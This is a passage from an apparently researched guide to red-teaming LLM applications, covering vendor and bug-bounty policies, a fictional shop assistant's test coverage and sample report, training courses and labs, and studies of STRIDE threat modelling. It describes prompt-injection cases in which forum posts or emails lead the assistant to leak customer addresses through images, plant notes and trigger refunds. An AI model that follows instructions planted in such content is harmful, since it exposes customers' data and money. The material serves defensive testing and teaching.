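Some findings concern products the shop doesn't own, and the companies responsible may not accept these findings as vulnerabilities. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Woods and Li, 2025) describes two views of AI flaws. One is that they need their own rules because they exploit what a model has learned. The other is that only the outcome matters, so a command that leaks private data is a vulnerability whether it exploits a database query or a model.

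Piao and colleagues studied the policies of 264 AI vendors, which mostly favour the second view. The policies accepted flaws in data access or authorisation in all 17 mentions, prompt injection in 10 of 14, jailbreaks in 3 of 11 and hallucinations in 1 of 7. These numbers are small because only 48 vendors mentioned AI flaws. The data end in August 2025. Vendors most often excluded a flaw because it had no demonstrable impact or was expected behaviour. The researchers also found that most public AI incidents involved unsafe content, so a narrow definition of vulnerability can leave out much of what goes wrong in practice.

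A related dispute is whether AI models should get CVEs, the numbered entries in a public catalogue of known software flaws. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* proposes asking whether the model has failed at its intended job in a way that breaks a security guarantee, and whether the problem is specific to that model, so that an entry would help people find and fix it. NVIDIA thinks the answer to both is almost always no, because any model can produce bad output from hostile input, so the flaw lies in the application that gave strangers access or acted on the output. It makes one exception, for models deliberately poisoned in training, because users can identify and replace the affected file.

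NVIDIA compares this with SQL injection, where the database works as designed and the application is at fault. NVIDIA is right that the application developer is the one who can act, but developers who use language models have no equivalent of the parameterised query. Models also differ in how often they follow injected text, and a buyer would want to know that even if it never appears in a vulnerability catalogue. NVIDIA sells AI products, so it has an interest in where the blame falls. Still, catalogue entries often fit its argument. EchoLeak's CVE was assigned to an application, Microsoft 365 Copilot, and The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* mentions three CVEs in Anthropic's tool server for working with code repositories.

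Bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, draw the line in similar places:

- **Google** accepts indirect injections that cause harmful actions. OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* gives the example of one that makes Google Home unlock a door. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* explains that it excluded jailbreaks partly because they usually affect only the user's own session. It also pays the first person to report a flaw, and it's hard to tell whether two jailbreaks are the same.
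- **OpenAI** accepts reports of hijacked agents, but the behaviour must be reproducible at least half the time. A separate private programme pays up to $50,000 for a universal jailbreak of its biology safeguards.
- **Anthropic** limits its main programme to infrastructure and code, and excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* covers universal jailbreaks, which reliably get forbidden answers whatever the request.

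OpenAI's 50% threshold probably keeps its reviewers from spending time on reports they can't reproduce. The shop shouldn't copy it, because the address leak in the shop's assistant works in only about 15% of attempts and wouldn't meet it. The shop can instead judge its findings by the four things it decided the assistant must never do. Anything that breaks one of those rules is a vulnerability, even if a vendor wouldn't call it one.

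### A stopping rule

Testers can always think of another attack, so they need to agree with the shop beforehand on how thoroughly to test each pair of source and sink. They can stop when they have tested every pair as thoroughly as agreed, every successful attack has a known cause and an owner, and they have found no new hypothesis worth pursuing in the last day of work. If time runs out first, they stop anyway and report what remains undone.

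The number of attempts is a poor measure by itself, since 60 copies of one email test very little. In this table, "fixed" means testers repeated prepared attacks, and "adapted" means they also changed the attacks after failures.

| Source and sink | Depth | Attempts | Successes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email to outgoing email | Adapted | 60 | 0, but 4 order lookups | No attachments |
| Forum to images | Adapted | 60 | 9 | No links |
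| Email to refunds | Adapted | 60 | 0 | No photographs |
| Forum to outgoing email | Fixed | 20 | 0 | No adapted attacks |
| Email to images | Fixed | 20 | 2 | Staff's mail program |
| Forum to notes | Adapted | 60 | 3 | One product only |
| Notes to refunds | Adapted | 40 | 6 | Staff sessions only |
| Chat to refunds | Fixed | 40 | 0 | No long conversations |
| Eight other pairs open to a customer or outsider | None | 0 | None | All untested |
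| Eight pairs open only to staff or the supplier | None | 0 | None | Outside the plan |

OWASP tells testers to treat gaps in testing as findings. If nobody has tested one of the ways documents enter the search index, the report should list that gap with the other problems. Each gap needs an owner and a rating based on the worst harm possible through the sink. The path from notes to outgoing email would rank high at the shop, because a planted note could keep sending out addresses until someone found it.

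### What the testers never imagined

This table, like the list of pairs it is based on, covers only routes that somebody thought of. Threat lists and a second team reduce this problem but don't remove it.

Monitoring can help because it runs while real attackers and customers use the system. In *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that companies should treat security failures as a normal part of running these applications. They recommend logging which passages the application retrieved, where each came from and whether its text has changed. A forum post that keeps appearing in unrelated conversations would then stand out. They also suggest flagging tool results that contain commands where there should be data.

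Their position paper has no measurements of how many attacks such monitoring would catch. Some of the monitoring signals also depend on imagining the attack first. A search for suspicious phrases, for example, could miss an email that reads like an ordinary request, as EchoLeak's did. Monitoring outcomes avoids some of this difficulty. The shop could compare every refund with the written policy each night. It could also keep an invented customer in the live database and check outgoing messages for that customer's address, which should never appear in them. Either check could expose an attack even if nobody had predicted the attacker's method.

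An alert is useful only if someone acts on it. Microsoft suggests preparing responses in advance, such as cutting off a tool automatically. Testers can trigger an alert and time how long the shop takes to stop further payments. They should also check that the assistant can't change its own logs, and that the shop protects them, since they may contain customers' addresses.

The shop should rerun its successful attacks before each release and whenever it changes the model, prompts or tools. It should also redraw the diagram after larger changes, because old attacks won't test a new route. Suppliers make some changes without notice. OWASP warns that a company may approve ordinary software and later receive an update containing an agent, which inherits the permissions the company gave the old product.

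### A sample report

**Security test of the shop assistant**

Two testers with access to the design documents spent two weeks attacking a copy of the assistant. They acted as a customer and as an outsider, and used invented customers and a test payment system.

An outsider can obtain a customer's home address by posting on the forum. The customer only has to ask the assistant an ordinary question. We recommend that the shop turn off images in replies today and keep them off until it fixes the first finding.

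| Priority | Finding | Evidence | Main cause | Fix and owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A forum post sends a customer's address to an outsider | 9 of 60 attempts; likely rate 8% to 26% | The chat page loads any image | Web team: allow images only from approved sites |
| 2 | A customer with two open chats gets one refund twice | 4 of 5 attempts | The refund tool doesn't lock the order | Payments team: lock the order until the first refund is complete |
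| 3 | A forum post leads to a saved note, then to an excluded refund in a staff session | Note: 3 of 60; refund: 6 of 40; whole chain completed once | Customers' notes load in staff sessions | Back-end team: keep these notes separate |
| 4 | A stranger's email makes the assistant look up a customer's order | 4 of 60 attempts; no data left the shop | The lookup tool is available during these runs | Back-end team: remove it from them |
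| 5 | Eight pairs of source and sink remain untested | See the coverage table | Lack of time | Security lead: test notes to outgoing email within a month |

In findings 1, 3 and 4, the model also followed instructions in text from a stranger. We have reported this to the model's provider, but the fixes above don't depend on the provider's response.

We didn't test attacks by staff or by the connector's supplier. In the pairs where every attempt failed, we made between 20 and 60 attempts, so an attack that works a few per cent of the time could still exist.

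The shop should repeat the successful attacks after each fix, and again whenever it changes the model, a prompt, a tool or the connector.

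## Courses, books and practice labs for newcomers

To write a report like the shop's, testers have to map an application, choose attacks, carry them out and find out why each successful attack worked. Most newcomers can already do part of this, usually because they come from web testing or machine learning. Several training companies launched courses for them in 2026, which differ in how much they teach about mapping an application before, or instead of, attacking it.

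### When a course teaches mapping

OffSec, a training company known for long practical exams, divides its AI-300 course into 11 modules. The second module in the syllabus (OffSec, 2026) covers reconnaissance, and learners practise finding AI applications, models and exposed services on a network without alerting the defenders. The next seven cover attacks on agents, groups of agents, retrieval, embeddings (the lists of numbers a search index uses to compare meanings), tool connections, the supply chain and infrastructure. The tenth covers threat modelling, and the last is an exercise against a simulated company.

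There is a good argument for teaching threat modelling this late. A learner who has never poisoned a search index may not see why the line between the forum and the index matters, and one who studies threat modelling just before the final exercise can use it immediately. But after seven modules of techniques, learners may be in the habit of picking a technique first and then looking for somewhere to use it. Reconnaissance only partly corrects this, because a list of exposed services doesn't show who wrote the text in the context window or whose permissions apply to a refund.

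The textbook *Practical AI Security* (No Starch Press) takes the opposite approach, mapping the system first and leaving most of the detail about attacks to later chapters. In the third chapter, the author uses their own phone to introduce the attack surface, meaning every route an attacker could use to get in, and then draws the system and its trust boundaries. In one exercise, readers draw a red box around the browser and list its threats, then a green box around the model's endpoint and list its controls. The author also regroups ATLAS's tactics under six broader headings, because newcomers to security can struggle to see how the originals apply to AI. Even so, readers have to place attacks such as model inversion on a diagram before they have learned how those attacks work. Most beginners would probably do better starting with a rough map and learning a few attacks before building a full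 threat model than with either order.

SANS, another training organisation, splits the subject by job. *SEC536*, a three-day course by Nethercott and Douglas on attacking AI systems, begins with how a model processes text. Before studying injection, students identify the parts of an application from outside and map every place where untrusted content can reach the context window, which is the list of sources the shop's testers made. But only one of the course's 15 labs is named after reconnaissance, and none is named after threat modelling. SANS teaches threat modelling in *SEC545*, a 20-lab course for defenders, so a tester who takes only SEC536 may get little practice with a company's design documents. For people with no AI experience, *SEC411* offers more than 24 hours of material and five labs.

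The security company SpecterOps offers an eight-hour course. Lagonsin (2026), in *SpecterOps & OpenAI launch AI security training course*, describes three areas: building and assessing systems that use language models, attacking them, and using AI in defensive work. Lagonsin lists threat modelling under the third area, so students may be practising how to write a threat model with a language model's help, rather than how to map an application that contains a language model. The first area teaches some of that mapping, since it includes reviewing a system's design. Schroeder (2026), in *Introducing Adversary Intelligence*, also puts building and evaluating before attacking.

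*AI Systems Security Specialist (eAIS)*, a certificate from INE, a company that trains network and security staff, gives more weight to defence. Secure design and controls make up 30% of the exam, attacks 25%, testing 20%, foundations 15% and safe use at work 10%. The foundations part includes mapping, where candidates analyse how data flows through a system. INE (2026) aims the certificate at people who are not AI engineers, including help desk staff, system administrators and students.

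Microsoft's *AI Red Teaming 101* is a free video series that learners can watch in any order. This is convenient for an engineer with one specific question, but it also lets a beginner skip straight to the attack demonstrations.

Hack The Box, a site where people practise breaking into computers, has a longer course for specialists called *AI Red Teamer*. It has 230 sections and a difficulty rating of "hard". According to a learner's review, *Hack The Box Academy*, the course starts with machine learning concepts, continues with prompt injection and attacks on models, and finishes with supply chains and deployment.

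| Course or book | Expected background | Where mapping comes | Practice | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OffSec, AI-300 | Security experience and basic knowledge of AI | Modules 2 and 10 of 11 | Labs and a final exercise | 24-hour exam and a report |
| Nethercott and Douglas, SEC536 | Web security and HTTP APIs | Before injection | 15 labs | Separate GIAC certificate |
| Lagonsin on SpecterOps | Work in security | Partly in the first of three areas | Labs | None mentioned |
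| INE, eAIS | IT or security, at entry level | Within a 15% exam area | Repeatable exercises | Exam |
| Microsoft, video series | Varied, including machine learning | Up to the learner | Demonstrations and labs | None mentioned |
| No Starch Press, textbook | Little security knowledge | Before most of the attacks | Drawing on a diagram | None |

The number of modules and labs on a topic is only a rough guide to the time spent on it. For example, a lab on poisoning a search index may include an hour of mapping that isn't obvious from its title.

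### What the exams reward

OffSec lists 50 to 100 hours of material for its *AI-300* course, with prices starting at $1,749. The course ends with an exam, for which OffSec publishes unusually detailed rules. Candidates get 24 hours to break into a simulated company network, then another 24 hours to submit a report.

The network has ten machines. Six of them form two separate chains of three, and a candidate starts each chain from one machine that is open to the public. Both chains lead to the server that manages the company's user accounts, which is worth 5 points. A standalone machine with an AI weakness is worth 15. In the chains, a machine with an AI weakness is worth 15 points and one with a traditional weakness is worth 10. The total is 100, so if $a$ of the six machines have AI weaknesses,

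$$15a + 10(6-a) + 15 + 5 = 100$$

and $a$ is 4. With the standalone machine, AI weaknesses account for 75 points, which is also the pass mark. But a candidate may need to get through a machine with a traditional weakness to reach one with an AI weakness. Nobody can pass by completing only one chain, because even three AI machines, the standalone machine and the accounts server add up to only 65.

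This is a goal-led test, so it has that method's strengths and gaps. OffSec requires a report that lets a competent reader repeat every attack by copying the commands, and may give no points for a successful attack without enough evidence. Documenting attacks this thoroughly is a good habit to learn. But candidates earn points only for the machines they break into. The last two machines have no deliberate weakness and carry no points, so a candidate gets no credit for showing that those machines resisted attack. The fifth finding in the shop's report, which listed eight untested pairs of source and sink, would also earn nothing.

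OffSec expects candidates to use AI tools at every stage and warns that anyone who doesn't will probably find the exam extremely challenging. Candidates should therefore practise checking an AI tool's answers against a log or a command's output.

Hack The Box's *Introducing the new HTB Certified Offensive AI Expert (HTB COAE)* describes a longer exam, in which candidates have seven days to assess a system and must submit a commercial-grade report at the end. The extra time should help people who like to map a system first. INE's exam objectives include documenting findings, checking fixes and judging the remaining risk, which testers also need to do after a successful attack. These descriptions don't show whether people who pass the exams become better testers.

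### One free lab, step by step

PortSwigger, which makes the widely used web testing tool Burp Suite, runs four free labs on language models. According to a learner's post, *Walkthrough*, the labs cover tools that give a model too much power, weaknesses in the functions it can call, indirect prompt injection through content that users post, and unsafe handling of the model's output. PortSwigger's *Web LLM attacks* teaches learners to identify the model's inputs, work out what data and functions it can reach, and then probe for weaknesses.

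PortSwigger's *Exploiting insecure output handling in LLMs* is the lab closest to the shop's top finding. The learner explores a website that has a live chat and is vulnerable to cross-site scripting (XSS), in which an attacker's text runs as code in another person's browser.

To find the inputs, the learner registers an account, logs in and looks around the site. The chat is an obvious input, but PortSwigger also asks for indirect ones, so the learner has to look for text that other people can write and the model might read, such as a product review. This trains the habit of listing sources before attacking. The learner should also write down which users' sessions each text can reach.

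PortSwigger also counts training data as an input and classes poisoned training data as a kind of indirect prompt injection. The shop's testers would distinguish poisoning from indirect injection, because an outsider can change what the assistant reads today by posting on the forum but can't easily change how someone else trained the model.

**Finding what the model can reach.** PortSwigger suggests asking the model which functions it can call, then asking for more detail about the interesting ones. This trains the learner to look for sinks before choosing an attack. As with the shop assistant, the model's answer is only a lead. It also omits a sink that this lab depends on, the chat page, which displays the model's reply without a function call.

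PortSwigger recommends trying classic web attacks against every function the model can call, which tests the software behind the model as well as the model itself. In this lab, the learner can separately test whether the page runs markup that appears in a reply and whether the model repeats markup from text it has read.

The labs use a live model, and PortSwigger warns that learners may have to reword a prompt or change the process slightly. Learners therefore find out early that one failure doesn't rule out an attack. But a lab is complete after one success, which doesn't show how often the attack works, so it's worth repeating a successful attack 20 times and recording every result.

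The lab's title also names the weakness, and its instructions set the goal, so the learner doesn't have to choose an attacker or decide when to stop. Learners can get some of the missing practice by writing a short finding afterwards, with a cause, a fix and an owner.

PortSwigger gives developers sound advice on fixes: treat every function the model can call as open to the public, enforce permissions in the application, and don't rely on prompts to block attacks. Beginners shouldn't rely on its suggestion, elsewhere on the page, that a well-integrated model can "understand" that it should ignore instructions in an email or web page. The reasons David C gives apply here, and PortSwigger itself goes on to describe ways around this defense.

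Comparing the four labs afterwards can teach more than any one of them. *Four ways LLM apps turn data into actions* (2026), an anonymous learner's account, concludes that the central problem is controlling when text may become an action. In the labs, text becomes a database command, an operating system command, part of a web page or a tool call. Though it comes from one person's account, this is a good list of sinks to look for in the next application.

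### How practice formats shape habits

Many people start with Gandalf, an online game from Lakera. The player tries to get a chatbot to reveal a password, and each level adds defences. The first exercise in PentesterLab's *AI Security* is simpler, because the model has no safeguards and the learner just asks for a secret key.

These games quickly teach people that a model's instructions can be bypassed, and how to reword a request and learn from a refusal. But the chat is the only source, the reply is the only sink, and no other user is involved, so there is nothing to map. Someone who trained only on such games might spend two weeks in the shop assistant's chat and never open the forum. PentesterLab's later exercises cover much more. The full set of 58 includes poisoned search indexes, leaks between customers, and tools that pass text to a database or operating system.

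*AI Red Teaming Playground Labs*, by Minnich, Lopez and Pouliot, provides the challenges from a course first taught at the Black Hat security conference in 2024. SourcePulse, in *AI-Red-Teaming-Playground-Labs*, counts 12 challenges at three levels, including some on indirect injection. Learners run the labs on their own computers but need access to a model through Microsoft's Azure service. They can also edit the challenges, so after solving one they could open its files, draw a diagram of the application and compare it with what they had guessed from the chat window.

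Deliberately vulnerable applications are better for practising mapping because they have parts the learner has to find. *AI Red Team Academy*, a free course of more than 60 hours, includes one such lab in each of its eight modules. The main drawback is that a small lab has few irrelevant parts. A learner who sees a file upload in one can guess that it matters, while a real application may have 50 features unrelated to the flaw.

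In a capture-the-flag contest, players prove that they have broken in by finding a hidden piece of text, the flag. Beginners can try one in Antisyphon Training's *Attacking and Defending AI*. Players learn to demand clear evidence, and the invented address in the shop's order records serves the same purpose as a flag. But contests reward speed, which leaves little time to draw a diagram. Every challenge also has a solution, so players get no practice at deciding that they have looked hard enough and found nothing.

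Threat modelling card games teach players to find threats by studying a system's design. In Elevation of Privilege, which Adam Shostack created while he worked at Microsoft, players put a diagram of their system on the table and take turns playing cards, each of which describes a threat from one of STRIDE's six categories. To score, a player has to explain how the threat could affect something on the diagram. For example, a player with a tampering card might point to an AI shopping assistant's saved notes and explain how a forum post could change them.

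The game needs no running software, and people from payments or customer service can play. It also reveals gaps in the diagram, since someone will ask where the notes are if nobody has drawn them. But the players never find out whether an attack works. The game also predates today's language models, so a group should add Shostack's newer PHANTOM-B prompts.

Reading exercises teach less than any of these formats. In one exercise from Loyola Marymount University's course notes, students read an article on AI risks and summarise the risks and remedies, perhaps in a table or on flash cards. This helps them remember the names of the risks. The exercise would be better if students also had to identify where each risk could occur in the shop's diagram.

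### What a web tester and a machine learning engineer each have to learn

Newcomers can judge from a course's prerequisites whether it suits them. The Linux Foundation's *Offensive AI Exploits and Security (LFWS320)* would be easier for web testers to start. It requires knowledge of web security, experience with a tool that intercepts web requests, and enough Python to read and change a script, but only a basic awareness of language models. A beginners' course from Black Hat, sold by Informa Connect, would be easier for machine learning engineers, because it requires intermediate Python and some machine learning, while general security knowledge is helpful but not required.

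TrustedSec's *Getting started using LLMs in application testing with an MVP* explains that web testers mostly look for new versions of problems they already know, such as injection and forged requests. Their experience with logins and permissions is also useful, and many of the shop's fixes require it. They have to learn how an application assembles a prompt, why retrieval returns one passage rather than another, and why the same input can give different results. They also have to accept that prompt injection has no fix equivalent to the parameterised query.

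Even familiar tools can mislead testers. TrustedSec's *LLMHaxor update* warns that testers who format messages incorrectly may not be testing the layer they think they are. If the shop's chat server rejects badly formed messages before they reach the model, a script could send 60 of them and report 60 failures without testing whether the model follows injected text. Testers can avoid this by checking the log for one attempt before they start the rest.

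Machine learning engineers usually understand tokens, randomness and error bars, but many need to learn how a browser decides which code to run, and why knowing who a user is doesn't settle what that user may do. Their habits from measuring models can also hinder them. They usually want a model's average performance on representative examples, while an attacker looks for one customer question that makes the attack work and then uses it every time.

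Even specialist AI certificates may assume web skills. *An Adventure into the Realm of AI Red Teaming*, a newcomer's diary, notes that Hack The Box's AI certificate lists its intermediate course on web attacks as a prerequisite. The newcomer decided to try anyway, knowing little Python or machine learning and no linear algebra.

Quarkslab's *From prompt to pwned* describes a red team exercise in which the company's testers started with a low-privileged account and combined several weaknesses in the model and the website to take over an administrator's account. The first weakness was that the application trusted the model. Someone who knew how to test only the website or only the model would probably have missed some of the weaknesses.

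The shop's results show a similar division. A web tester would be more likely to try the double refund, which doesn't depend on the model's judgement. A machine learning engineer might be quicker to object that all 60 attempts to plant a note involved a single product. Two newcomers with these backgrounds who work together should swap jobs for part of the test. The web tester could design the repeated trials, and the engineer could intercept a chat request and try to change the customer's identity.

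### A study sequence with the shop assistant

A newcomer can practise the whole process on the shop assistant, first on paper and then on a small copy they build. Each stage produces something another person can check.

| Stage | Work | Product | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Trace the message about the cracked kettle | An invented context window with an author beside every part | Tool descriptions, saved notes and the forum post all appear, and no part lacks an author |
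| 2 | Draw the application | A diagram with its trust boundaries | Another person can follow the refund and say whose permissions apply at each boundary |
| 3 | Match sources to sinks | A table of 24 pairs and three attack hypotheses | 16 pairs are open to a customer or outsider, and 12 of those can affect someone else's session |
| 4 | Complete PortSwigger's four labs | The source, sink, cause and fix for each | Each fix would still work if the model obeyed the attacker |
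| 5 | Build a small copy | A chat, a searchable forum, invented orders and a page that displays images | The log contains every context window, and the order lookup works without the model |
| 6 | Test the forum-to-image hypothesis | A record of 20 ordinary questions and 60 attacks | Another person counts the same successes in the server log |
| 7 | Fix the flaw and report it | A one-page report | A colleague can repeat the attack from the report and confirm that the fix stops it |

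The first three stages need only paper, and a group could do them in a day. Learners should finish their own diagram and table before looking at the ones worked out for the shop. If they count more or fewer than 16 open pairs, they should first recheck the help articles, tool descriptions and saved notes.

In stage 4, a learner's entry for the output handling lab might read: "Another user's text reaches the chat page, which runs markup in the reply. The page should display replies as plain text." An entry that proposes only a stricter system prompt fails the check, because the attack would work again whenever the model didn't follow the prompt.

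The copy in stage 5 can be very small, with no refunds, email or connector. Learners can follow a basic retrieval tutorial and add the forum posts and orders themselves. They should use invented customers, keep the copy off the public internet and read the model provider's rules before testing. A web tester may need help with the search index, and a machine learning engineer with the login.

For stage 6, the learner first runs the ordinary questions as a baseline, then spreads the 60 attacks over 12 kettle questions. If no attack succeeds, the learner should test each layer separately to find which one stopped them. A weak or blocked attack is still useful if the learner records where it failed.

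After the report, a colleague should change the copy without telling the learner how. They might let the assistant save notes, add order records to the search index, or fix the remaining flaws and add nothing. The learner then has one day to update the diagram, test the new version and write down what they tried, what they found and which pairs they didn't test. If the colleague added nothing, a good report lists no new vulnerabilities, and the colleague can judge it by checking its list of tested pairs against the logs.

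## Evidence on whether the methods and the training work

Drawing diagrams, filling in tables and taking courses take time that a tester could spend attacking the application. The value of that time depends on whether structured methods find more flaws than unguided search, whether those flaws matter, and whether training helps testers find more flaws or more important ones. The best-documented experiments tested STRIDE, a method in which analysts check each part of a diagram for six kinds of threat, on ordinary software. They show fairly clearly what people find and miss with STRIDE, but much less about how the same people would have done without it.

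### What students found with STRIDE

*A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique* (Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, 2013) covers 57 master's students over three years of a university course. In the first two years, 41 students in ten teams analysed a news publisher's system for producing and selling digital editions. They attended three two-and-a-half-hour lectures and received about 50 pages of documentation and a catalogue of example threats. Each team drew a data flow diagram, worked through the catalogue and wrote up the threats it found. Two security experts then marked the reports.

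On average, a team reported 21.1 correct threats and 4.9 incorrect ones, and missed 38.7. Researchers usually turn such counts into two rates:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\text{correct}}{\text{correct}+\text{incorrect}},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{\text{correct}}{\text{correct}+\text{missed}}$$

Average precision was 81% and average recall was 36%. Each team spent about 25 person-hours on the work, half of them writing up the threats. In the third year, 16 students analysed a version of the system that already had login and permission controls, and precision and recall were both slightly lower.

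The experts in this study counted a catalogue entry as missed if it applied to the system and the team had given no example of it, so a missed threat is not necessarily a real flaw. Because the students had the same catalogue in front of them, the 36% measures how thoroughly they used the method's own list, and it excludes any flaws outside that list.

No team worked without STRIDE, but an informal comparison is possible for the third year, when all four teams wrote security requirements for logins and permissions both before and after using it. The first time, all four assumed that some kind of login existed, although the task required them to address it. Afterwards they asked for passwords that are hard to guess, sessions that expire, and a way for the system to prove its identity to customers. These improvements are encouraging, but the students had also spent much longer with the system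 by then, and a second look without STRIDE might have produced some of them.

### One method against another

In *Two architectural threat analysis techniques compared* (2018), Tuma and Scandariato had 110 master's students analyze threats to a system that monitors homes through sensors. Of the 27 teams, 14 examined each element of their diagram separately, and the other 13 examined interactions, such as a sensor sending a reading to the device that collects readings. All the students had four hours of training and a four-hour lab, and one of the researchers prepared an answer key for each team's diagram.

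| Study and method | Teams | Correct | Incorrect | Missed | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scandariato and colleagues, first two years | 10 | 21.1 | 4.9 | 38.7 | 25.1 person-hours |
| Tuma and Scandariato, by element | 14 | 14.3 | 14.2 | 8.8 | 3.5 hours |
| Tuma and Scandariato, by interaction | 13 | 11.6 | 15.0 | 11.8 | 3.95 hours |

The teams that worked by element had a recall of 62%, against 49% for the others. That was the only significant difference in the overall results. Precision averaged 60% in both groups. These rates aren't comparable with the earlier study's because the system, the version of STRIDE and the way of counting missed threats were different.

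*A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022) repeated the comparison. This time the teams that worked by interaction did better, according to *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (2024), but the differences in productivity and precision were not significant. A team can therefore choose whichever version it finds easier.

Teams in the 2018 experiment were more likely to be right about data flows that crossed a trust boundary, which supports marking the boundaries before looking for threats. They were also unsure where to draw those boundaries, and many of their insider threats were unrealistic. About 30% of the threats they reported were duplicates, partly because teams invented threats to fill every box in the STRIDE table.

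The evidence for attack trees is weaker. Scandariato and colleagues describe an experiment by Opdahl and Sindre in which 63 students compared attack trees with misuse cases, which describe how someone could abuse each function of a system. The students seemed to find more threats with attack trees, but Opdahl and Sindre did not check whether those threats were correct.

### Finding the threats that matter

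Counting threats gives a trivial threat the same weight as a disastrous one. In *Finding security threats that matter*, Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues compared STRIDE with a variant called eSTRIDE in two industrial case studies. In ordinary STRIDE, analysts list threats first and judge the risk afterwards, while in eSTRIDE they start with the risk. Analysts found the same number of threats in a given time with both methods, but twice as many high-priority ones with eSTRIDE.

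This is the best evidence here for starting with assets and unacceptable outcomes, as the shop did when it wrote its four rules for the assistant. But the priorities were judgements about a design, and nobody attacked a running system to check whether the high-priority threats were real. Two case studies are also a small sample.

*Finding Security Threats That Matter* (2019), an earlier paper on a single case, shows that a raw count of threats can mislead. The STRIDE team documented 27 threats and the eSTRIDE team 13, but 15 of the STRIDE team's lacked enough information, usually because the team had not identified an attack scenario or a weakness. That left the STRIDE team with 12 usable threats, compared with the eSTRIDE team's 13. The shop's testers avoid this problem by naming an attacker, a source and a sink in every hypothesis.

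### What carries over to AI applications

People working through a long list will probably still skip entries, repeat themselves and write vague descriptions when the system contains a model. The advice to concentrate on boundaries and serious harms should still apply too.

The percentages don't measure how often a threat would succeed, because the students analysed documents and never tried an attack. That matters more for an AI application, where an attack may work in one chat out of 20. The STRIDE catalogue also had no entry for a model that follows instructions in a stranger's forum post, so the students would have missed the shop's most serious flaw even if recall had been 100% instead of 36%.

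Even a careful analysis depends on what the analysts assume about the model. *Cyber Threat Modeling of an LLM-Based Healthcare System* applies STRIDE to a medical assistant with 33 data flows, but it assumes that the model's output is trustworthy and so leaves out over-reliance on that output. The paper usefully shows how to diagram such a system, but it doesn't measure how many flaws the method finds.

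### Tests of threat modelling on AI applications

Jedrzejewski and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that there was no agreed benchmark for judging a threat model. Newer studies each use their own measure, and readers can easily mistake a threat model's agreement with a list or an expert for the discovery of a flaw.

*Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (Adamov, Fucci and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring real flaws. The researchers took two deliberately vulnerable applications and gave two tools the design and a data flow diagram of each. One tool, Microsoft's Threat Modeling Tool, is based on STRIDE. The other, ThreMoLIA, uses a language model and several threat lists, some specific to AI.

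One of the applications, a practice bank, had 63 known flaws. Microsoft's tool covered 35 of them and missed all 10 in the AI customer support. ThreMoLIA covered 46 when it had only the diagram. When the researchers added documentation and combined two sets of results, it covered 58, including all 10 AI flaws. Of the 53 other flaws, it covered 48 and Microsoft's tool covered 35, so AI knowledge explains less than half of the overall gap of 23.

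The study's setup favours ThreMoLIA. Its developers ran the study and didn't count false positives, so a tool could list more threats, and have more chances to cover a flaw, without penalty. ThreMoLIA's underlying model, GPT-5, may also have seen the applications in training, although the researchers changed the applications' names. Since no people took part, the study can't show whether either tool beats a tester working without one.

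*Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested three methods designed for AI on one company's system, which reads customers' emails and writes market reports. It compared the results with OWASP's 2025 list of ten risks, nine of which applied to the system. Two of the methods covered four of those nine risks. The third, based on STRIDE, covered three and left out prompt injection, even though the system reads email from outsiders.

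None of the three covered excessive agency, supply chain risks or improper output handling, the weakness behind the shop's most serious finding. But the researchers measured coverage of a list and didn't check whether the company's system had any of these flaws. They also cite Mbaka and colleagues, who found that written descriptions of a system and its threats are sometimes more useful than a data flow diagram for judging whether an analysis is complete. A tester should therefore keep the written scenarios beside the diagram.

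Other studies measure agreement:

- For *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), researchers listed threats to a protocol that lets AI agents make payments, then ran a tool called STRIDE-GPT on five versions of the system. All 124 threats it generated matched something on their list. The tool and the list used the same definitions, though, and a language model judged the matches. If both had missed a flaw, the result would have looked the same.
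- Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues (2025), in *A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools*, compared 56 generated threat models with the work of human novices and experts on two systems that use biometric login. The six tools did poorly by comparison, especially at finding the threats that experts had found.
- *Extracting Threats from System Descriptions with LLMs* tested three models on 24 system descriptions with 745 known threats. The models also suggested plausible threats that were not on the list. A score based on the list can't tell whether those were discoveries or mistakes.

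The IT company inovex reports that, in informal trials, its threat modelling chatbot started with common threats and was hard to steer towards flaws in business logic, such as the gift card refund that a thief could use to launder money. The company gives no measurements, but its account fits the poor results on expert-level threats.

The comparisons of human and automated attackers described earlier counted successful attacks, but they didn't compare testers who had mapped an application with testers who hadn't.

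### How practitioners picture the systems

A method might help by giving testers a better mental model of the application. To test this, researchers first need to know what mental models people already have. In *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021), Bieringer and colleagues interviewed practitioners and asked them to make drawings. The researchers then described several kinds of attacker and asked how each attack would work in the participant's own set-up. They believed theirs was the first study of mental models in this field.

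The study predates today's applications built on language models, but its method is still useful. Many people can define indirect prompt injection, but fewer could point to the places where a stranger's text enters their own product. A training company could ask learners to draw these entry points before and after a course and compare the drawings with the real system.

Newer studies have interviewed red teamers. *Organization Matters* asked people in industry and at universities the same questions, including how they would describe red teaming. At least five participants were university researchers in their twenties, so their answers may not reflect how hired testers examine a product. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) interviewed 22 people who create or reuse collections of test prompts. The researchers based their questions on each participant's published work, to make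 participants less likely to describe an idealised version of what they did.

An interview can't show which steps a tester skips under pressure. A tester who says they always draw a diagram of the system first may skip it when the deadline is two days away. To find out, a researcher would have to watch them work or collect their notes.

### Training, skill and confidence

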